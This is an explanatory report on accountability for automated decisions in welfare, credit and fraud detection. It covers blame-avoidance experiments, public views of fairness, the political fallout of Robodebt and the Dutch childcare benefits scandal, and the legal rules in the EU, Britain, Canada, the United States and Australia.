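If a woman has a 60% chance of getting a $300 debt cancelled on appeal, appealing will save her $180 on average. But if she has to take two unpaid days off work, at $120 each, she will be $60 worse off on average, even with no extra penalty. At that cost and chance of winning, no debt below $400 is worth contesting. An agency could take $300 from each of 10,000 people, $3 million in all, and hear mainly from those angry enough to appeal at a loss. Complaints are therefore more likely to expose a large harm to one person than small harms to many.

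The effects of these obstacles multiply. If 70% of the people wrongly charged read the notice, half of those can tell what is wrong with it, and 40% of those think an appeal is worthwhile, only 14% will appeal. An agency that treats silence as agreement will then count 86% of its mistakes as correct decisions. Silence was a poor sign of a correct decision in Michigan, where the unemployment agency eventually reversed 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

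*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) distinguishes accountability directly to the public from accountability through auditors. Auditors are better suited to systems whose mistakes people cannot see, because they can routinely check a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody contested. Outsiders can sometimes audit a system too. ProPublica journalists never saw the COMPAS program, but they compared its scores with people's later criminal records and found what they considered bias against Black defendants. The company behind COMPAS disputed their standard of fairness.

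But an inspection is only as good as its evidence, and Australia's Ombudsman had accepted a department's word that Robodebt was lawful.

### Does an algorithm protect officials from blame?

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Christopher Hood later grouped their methods of avoiding blame into three kinds: presenting a decision in a better light, giving it to someone else to make, and adopting a rule that leaves nobody a choice. Automation makes the last two easier, since a minister can point to the supplier and to a formula that treats everyone alike. *Blame the Machine?* reviews research in which people delegated unpopular decisions partly to escape blame, and those affected often blamed whoever carried out the decision.

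If the theory applies to algorithms, an official who makes a mistake by following one should get less blame than an official who decides alone, and one who makes a mistake by overriding it should get more.

Researchers tested both predictions in 2021 on 2,765 Americans. Participants read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation. The man then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

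Participants blamed the judge who followed the algorithm's advice more than the judge who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale, and the judge who rejected the advice by about 6% more. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. The effects of the different kinds of advice were small, between 0.16 and 0.28 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly between human and algorithmic advice.

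A second experiment, with 1,423 people in 2022, found smaller effects in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that following the algorithm gave the judge no protection. Some participants thought that a judge who agreed with it had given up her duty to use her own judgement, which may explain why agreeing did not help her. Participants with the most trust in experts blamed her more for rejecting the advice, while those with the least trust tended to excuse her.

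Officials may still expect an automated score to protect them from blame. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation from Kentucky's risk score made judges about 50% more likely to decide leniently on bail. The researcher who found this suggests that judges expected some of the blame to fall on the score if a defendant reoffended. They may also have thought the score was informative. But if officials do defer to a score because they fear blame, the fact that the public would not have excused them has little effect on their decisions.

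Results from other countries and settings differ. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands for *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* and found that they held a public body no less responsible when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. But the 1,098 Chinese citizens in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2024) did blame the authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. They blamed the authorities more when they learned how deserving the victims were.

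Companies may also get some protection from blame. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the organisation responsible, mainly because they did not think the algorithm acted out of prejudice.

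The Dutch and Chinese studies differ in both country and kind of mistake, so we cannot tell which difference mattered. The childcare benefits scandal may have led Dutch participants to look for the agency behind the algorithm. The hiring studies suggest that blame depends partly on motive. If so, using software should reduce blame more for an employer accused of sexism than for a judge accused of carelessness. All these experiments used invented cases, and the public rarely judges real officials from a neutral written summary.

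In a Dutch study, participants assigned more responsibility to a public body that had developed the algorithm itself than to one that had obtained it from outside. This should particularly worry legislators because it gives an agency that wants to avoid blame a reason to hire a supplier, even if the agency then knows less about its own system. Better explanations may not change how people assign blame, since Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that whether an AI system was explainable had no effect on how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. Explanations are still worth requiring because claimants need them to appeal.

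The English exam grades led to the same contest over blame in a real case. *The algorithm will screw you*, an analysis of Twitter posts, found that people most commonly described the algorithm as acting on its own, which shifted blame towards it, though they also blamed Ofqual and the government. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The head of Ofqual and the top civil servant at the education ministry lost their posts within weeks, while the minister kept his for another year.

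### A favourable outcome or a fair procedure

People who get what they asked for may call any procedure fair, so to learn whether people accept automatic decisions as such, researchers have to keep the outcome the same and change only who or what makes the decision.

How fair people find an automatic decision depends heavily on whether it favours them. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) asked nearly 600 online workers about an algorithm that awarded a professional qualification. Workers rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their ratings more than learning that it was heavily biased against some groups. High satisfaction with an automated benefit system may therefore reflect only that it approves most applicants.

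But how a decision is made also affects whether people consider it fair. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed participants identical assessments, which they rated as less fair when the assessments were attributed to an algorithm. In a German experiment on policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees, participants rated fully automatic decisions the least fair. Part of the gap arose because participants expected different levels of accuracy, so better evidence about a system's performance might narrow it.

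In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked people in Britain to choose between systems for handling visa and parking permit applications. More human involvement generally made a system more acceptable but had less effect on how fair people considered it. For parking permits, participants preferred officials to have only limited discretion. High accuracy, openness and a right of appeal increased both acceptance and perceived fairness.

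*Algorithmic governance*, which compared 842 senior administrators with 3,245 citizens in Finland, found that transparency and human discretion both made decisions about child protection seem more legitimate. These preferences seem sensible, because a child protection case involves many more facts that no form anticipates than a parking permit application does.

Opinions also depend on the comparison people have in mind. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey of 11,000 Europeans in which reminders of human weaknesses made AI decisions seem less problematic. A government could therefore win support for a poor system by talking about tired and biased officials. Respondents in such surveys also have nothing at stake, so their answers are weak evidence of how a trader would feel if her bank automatically froze her account,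 however openly the bank explained it.

### Trust, turnout and votes

There is little evidence that automation scandals reduce trust in government or lose politicians votes, and the evidence on votes is almost entirely anecdotal.

Survey experiments offer the best evidence on trust. In one on taxation, welfare and policing, participants trusted the government more when they read that AI had made it more efficient, but also felt citizens had less control. Trust fell sharply when the descriptions emphasised that the systems were hard to understand, challenge or reverse. The experiment measured immediate reactions to a description, not how long they last. Trust in the Dutch parliament fell steeply after 2020, but the country also went through a pandemic, a long dispute over farming and a rise in energy prices then, so nobody can say how much of the fall the childcare benefits scandal caused.

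The election results were also mixed, with examples to support either theory. In March 2021, two months after his cabinet resigned over the scandal, Mark Rutte's party gained a seat. The Socialist Party, whose MP Renske Leijten had helped to expose the scandal, fell from 14 seats to nine. Pieter Omtzigt, the Christian Democrat who had worked with her, received more than 340,000 personal votes. He founded a party that won 20 of the 150 seats in 2023 and lost all of them two years later.

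Australian voters re-elected the governing coalition in May 2019, while Robodebt was still running, and removed it in May 2022. Two by-elections in 2023 come closer to testing whether voters punished politicians for the scheme, because both replaced former ministers responsible for it. In April, Labor won Alan Tudge's seat, the first time in a century that an Australian government had taken a seat from the opposition at a by-election. In July, eight days after the Royal Commission published its criticism of Stuart Robert, his party kept his seat and increased its share of the vote. Local candidates and the cost of living also influenced both results. In the American experiment on the drunk driver, the judge's use of the algorithm made no difference to whether participants would vote for her.

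A scandal might also stop its victims from voting. The political scientist Joe Soss interviewed 50 American welfare clients in the 1990s and found that people who felt powerless at the benefits office often concluded that the whole government was unresponsive. His interviewees dealt with human caseworkers. An automatic system could have a weaker effect if people blame the computer, or a stronger one if they have nobody to talk to. Dutch turnout fell from about 82% in 2017 to 79% in 2021, but the pandemic could easily explain the drop. Voting is compulsory in Australia, so turnout there would reveal little.

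Michigan would be a better place to look because its unemployment agency knows which people it accused by computer, and the state records who voted in each election. Researchers with access to both sets of records could compare how often falsely accused people voted, before and after the accusation, with turnout among similar claimants whom the software never flagged. No published study appears to have done this.

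## What the law requires

The EU bans agencies and companies from leaving a serious decision about a person entirely to software unless one of three exceptions applies. Britain dropped that ban for most decisions in February 2026 and now relies on people's right to have a decision reviewed afterwards. Canadian federal agencies score each system's likely impact, and a person must make the final decision if the score is high. The United States and Australia have no general rule on when software may decide alone. People there depend on constitutional rights, the laws of particular industries and, in Australia from December 2026, a new duty of disclosure.

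### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A refused payment at a supermarket probably doesn't affect a customer significantly enough, but a freeze on the account that receives her wages probably does.

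Software may still make such a decision alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A parliament can pass a law that lets a welfare agency stop benefits by computer, but the law must contain its own suitable safeguards. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, the agency or company also needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

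The ban applies whether or not anyone complains. But if a company can rely on a contract or consent, the person affected has to ask for a human reviewer, so someone who never opens the message saying her account was closed will not get one.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's highest court first interpreted Article 22 in the SCHUFA case of December 2023, more than five years after the article began to apply. (Biber calls the proceedings the first of their kind.) SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached its assessment. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

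The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The EU judges worried that the applicant would otherwise get no explanation from anyone. The lender could not explain the score because it had not calculated it, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision that was officially the lender's.

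After this ruling, a refusal may still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs it. If she rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score in effect determines the outcome. This is much less clear if she rejects only 60, and the court did not say how much reliance counts as heavy. A scoring company's own legal duties now depend on how closely each client follows its scores, which the company may not know.

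### What a company has to explain

In February 2025, the court considered what people must be told about automated decisions, in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian phone company had refused the contract because the customer failed an automatic credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and the customer argued that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it.

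The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a company could say that she would have passed with one fewer late payment. She could then check whether the payments were really late.

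A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

Public agencies can face stricter demands for openness. Biber reports that the Swedish town of Trelleborg, which had automated some welfare decisions, told a journalist that the system's source code was a trade secret. A court ruled that the code was a public document. Access to the code helps journalists and researchers more than it helps most claimants, who need to know which fact to dispute.

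### The EU's proposed changes

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The package would rewrite Article 22 to state that organisations may make automatic decisions in the same three situations, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

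The second change matters more. Today a regulator can object that a lender with 50 applications a week could easily have its employees decide them, but under the proposal that objection would fail. EDRi (2026) criticised the new wording as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. That fairly describes the change in form, but the exceptions would still limit what companies can do.

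National governments seem to have resisted changes to the structure of Article 22 of the GDPR. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that these changes appeared to have been dropped from the governments' compromise text. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the position's GDPR provisions, including those on pseudonymised data, research and AI, but does not list a change to Article 22.

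The European Parliament still has to settle its own position, which Rudl (2026) expects it to do in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The two sides will start negotiating only after that, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 remains the law until they agree on a change.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

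The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that help decide who can receive welfare (Mark and Morison, *Governing AI Decision-Making*, 2025). Developers must design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

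These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that governments confirmed the deal in May, and the EU adopted it on 29 June. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

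These duties would probably not apply to several of the systems that caused the most trouble. The AI Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging would almost certainly fall outside it. The Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk, but not software that detects financial fraud. Customers whose banks freeze their accounts on suspicion of fraud will therefore have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

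### Britain's permission with safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Restrictions similar to the old ones still apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

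*Everything, everywhere, all at once* (2025), an article the British campaign group Big Brother Watch published while the bill was before Parliament, objects that ordinary data can also lead to discrimination. It cites a police tool in Durham that used postcodes to predict reoffending. Nationality is another example, because the law does not classify it as sensitive, and the Dutch tax authority used it in its childcare benefits model. But the group overstates its case when it claims that people would have no way to challenge these decisions, because the Act requires that they have one.

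The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Whoever applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automatic evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. The word "meaningful" improves on the old text because an employee who approves every result without reading the file should not count as meaningful involvement. The Act does not define the word further, but ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare particular kinds of involvement meaningful or not.

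Big Brother Watch fears that such regulations could legitimise token review, and cites a tool that the Department for Work and Pensions uses for a sickness benefit. The software suggests a match for each claim, and an official then reviews the case. In its own risk assessment, the department acknowledges that officials might simply accept the suggestion.

Token review can leave a claimant worse off than no review. If nobody reviews her claim, the Act entitles her to be told about the automatic decision and to ask for a person to look at it. If an official clicks "approve" and the department successfully presents this as meaningful involvement, she loses both rights. Article 22 has the same problem, so it mattered that the Amsterdam court made Uber prove what its reviewers had done. A British claimant can make the same argument, but she first has to suspect that the official didn't really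 review her claim.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that help officials decide as well as those that decide alone, so an agency can't escape it by adding a nominal reviewer. Before launching a system, the agency must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The score, calculated as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels.

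| Level | Score | Expected effect on people | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and easily reversed | Software |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | Only a person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | Only a person |

At level III and above, people must also take part at specific points before the final decision. At every level, the agency must test its data for bias and tell people how they can challenge a decision. If a system at level II or above contributes to refusing someone a benefit, the agency must explain why.

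The directive sensibly considers reversibility, since a wrong decision about a parking permit inconveniences a driver, but a family that loses its home after a wrong benefit decision may never get it back. However, agencies answer the questions about their own systems, and the immigration department gave its visa triage system a low rating although applicants reported long waits.

An agency can also lower a system's impact score by adopting safeguards. If it earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the assessment takes 15% off the score. A system that scores 58% would be at level III, but the deduction would bring it down to about 49%, which is level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. This rewards good precautions, but wrongly losing a benefit is just as serious for the person affected as it was before the deduction.

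The directive is a Canadian government policy that binds most federal agencies. It does not cover provinces or private companies, so ordinary law applies to them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements to a customer. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ruled for the customer, whereas Joseph Pintarich lost his case against the Australian tax office.

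### American due process

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Welfare benefits count as property once someone is legally entitled to them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required states to hold a hearing before cutting off welfare, because a wrongful cut could leave a family without food or rent during the appeal.

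Six years later the court took a less demanding approach in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed a questionnaire and medical reports, and he argued that they should have held a hearing first. The court ruled against him. To decide what procedure the government owes someone, a court must consider:

1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far another procedure would reduce it;
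3. the government's interests, including the cost of the extra procedure.

The majority thought Eldridge had less at stake than a welfare recipient, because disability benefits did not depend on need. It also considered medical reports fairly reliable, and Eldridge could have received back payments if he won a later hearing. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had already lost its home and furniture.

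Suppose a state's software cuts a disabled woman's home care by $6,000 a year. She has a lot to lose, because back payments cannot make up for months without help to wash or eat. The risk of a mistake depends on the software, and nobody may know that risk until an expert examines the program. If 30% of the cuts are wrong and an examination would reduce this to 5%, the examination is worth an expected $1,500 a year to her (0.25 × $6,000). If it costs $200,000, a court that considers only her case will probably refuse to require it.

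Citron identified this weakness in 2008. Deciphering a program has a high fixed cost, but correcting it benefits everyone whose case it decides. If the same software cut the care of 1,000 people, the examination would be worth $1.5 million, and it would cover its cost if the software affected 134 people. A court could take this into account, because the *Mathews* majority wrote that procedures should suit the general run of cases. But a claimant has to ask the court to do so, and she is more likely to succeed in a class action than alone.

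A hearing may not help much if the hearing officer trusts the computer, and Citron warns that officers tend to assume a program is correct. She adds that the benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step. Under federal Medicaid rules, a state must usually give ten days' notice of a cut and keep providing the service if the recipient requests a hearing before the cut takes effect. If no request arrives in time, the cut can go ahead, even if the notice went to an old address.

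### Federal guidance and sectoral laws

Due process does not bind private companies, and Congress has not passed a general law on automated decisions, though laws for particular sectors cover some of them. A lender that refuses an application for credit must give the specific main reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. But the rules do not normally treat a refused card payment at a checkout as a refusal of credit, so the bank does not have to give the customer those reasons. Discrimination law can also apply to companies that supply decision software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 ruling that allowed a claim against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

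The main guidance for federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone. This applies even if a person oversees the decision, so the memo, like Canada's directive, also covers partly automated systems. Agencies had a year to test these systems, assess their effects, train their operators and provide human oversight. They must also offer a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. An agency that can't meet the requirements must stop using the system or get a waiver from its own chief AI officer.

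The memo left out some protections that the Biden administration had introduced in 2024, including duties to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and, where practicable, to let them choose to have a human decide instead. It also applies only to the federal government, while the failures in Michigan, Arkansas, West Virginia and Colorado all involved state agencies.

### Australia after Robodebt

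Robodebt was unlawful because it averaged people's income, not because a computer did the calculation. Australian social security law already allowed officials to use computer programs to make decisions, and treated those decisions as if the head of the department had made them.

In November 2023 the government accepted, at least in principle, the Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department then consulted on a common legal framework for federal agencies. The most concrete general reform so far is Parliament's 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act. It takes effect on 10 December 2026 and applies to federal agencies and to most businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million.

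These organisations must state in their privacy policies if a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. They must also disclose programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to such a decision. The policy must describe the kinds of information and decisions involved.

The new duty would have required Robodebt's operators to disclose, in the department's privacy policy, that a program used tax records to identify overpayments. It would probably not have made them disclose the averaging, and it would not have given anyone a human reviewer. A recipient would have had to read the policy and guess that it explained her letter. Lawyers and journalists are more likely to read such policies and might ask better questions as a result.

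Experience elsewhere suggests that governments may be slow to comply. According to Mark and Morison, the Dutch public register listed only 5% of the AI systems that government bodies had reported to auditors. Big Brother Watch counted 47 entries in Britain's register a year after central government departments had to start publishing them.

### Has regulation softened?

Mark and Morison argue that governments have favoured innovation over precaution since 2024. They compared policy documents from the United States, the EU and China, published between 2020 and early 2025. American policymakers worried about falling behind, Europeans about losing public trust and Chinese officials about social stability. Yet all three, in their view, have moved towards lighter regulation. One of their examples is that the EU withdrew a proposed AI liability law in February 2025, days after announcing a €200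 billion investment programme.

Much of what has happened since their research supports them. The EU delayed the main high-risk duties by 16 months, Britain dropped its general ban, and Washington removed duties to notify people. In October 2026 EU governments also backed a clause that would make it easier to process personal data for AI. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), called this "digital expropriation", although people would keep a right to object. The clause mainly concerns which data companies may use, so it is weaker evidence about automatic decisions.

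The main counterevidence comes from enforcement, including the Dutch regulator's fine against Uber. The EU's highest court has interpreted people's rights broadly in both credit-scoring cases, and the Platform Work Directive gives drivers and couriers more protection. China does not fit the proposed dates very well either, since Mark and Morison themselves trace the softening there to 2022.

These facts are compatible because enforcement takes years. The Uber fine was for conduct from 2018 to 2022 under a law the EU adopted in 2016, so it is weak evidence of what legislators want now. Mark and Morison are mostly right about new legislation and guidance, but older laws have become stricter in practice as courts and regulators apply them. If the EU weakens Article 22 in 2027, regulators could still be fining companies for earlier violations several years later.

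### Nobody has to approve the threshold

A company could comply with all these laws and still choose a threshold that does more harm than good. The invented bank that lowered its fraud threshold from 70 to 50 stopped 15 more frauds and wrongly refused 600 more payments. If the law treated each refusal as a significant decision, the bank could notify all 600 customers, explain their scores and have an employee review every complaint. The employee might release some of the payments but would have no authority to move the threshold back to 70. A customer could prove that her own payment was genuine without learning that the bank had wrongly refused 599 others.

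Some laws require an organisation to examine the system as a whole. The GDPR requires an organisation to assess the risks before it starts large-scale automatic evaluation of people, but not to publish the assessment. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to state how accurate they are. Canada's directive also requires outside review of systems at level II and above. None of these rules sets an acceptable ratio of false positives to false negatives, and they generally don't give the people affected a say in it. By contrast, an American reactor owner needs the regulator's approval to change a safety limit in its licence, and members of the public can ask for a hearing.

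Discrimination law can reach a threshold if it harms one group more than another. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, apply this idea to a threshold that determines when software gives its advice to a human decision-maker. A lender's model estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will repay. Its uncertainty, in bits, is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

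Uncertainty is highest, at 1, when *p* is 50%, and falls to zero when *p* is 0% or 100%. If the lender sets the threshold at 0.8, the model withholds its prediction whenever *p* is between about 24% and 76%, and a loan officer decides without it.

If a lender withholds a model's prediction whenever the model is uncertain, a loan officer has to decide without it. Models tend to be less certain about people from groups with little credit history in the data, so more of these applicants end up in the slower manual process, where the result depends on the individual officer. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this practice could be unlawful under Britain's Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. They think a lender would face less legal risk if it always showed the prediction and added a warning when the model was uncertain. It is unclear whether the warning would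 lead to better decisions, because people often misunderstand information about uncertainty.
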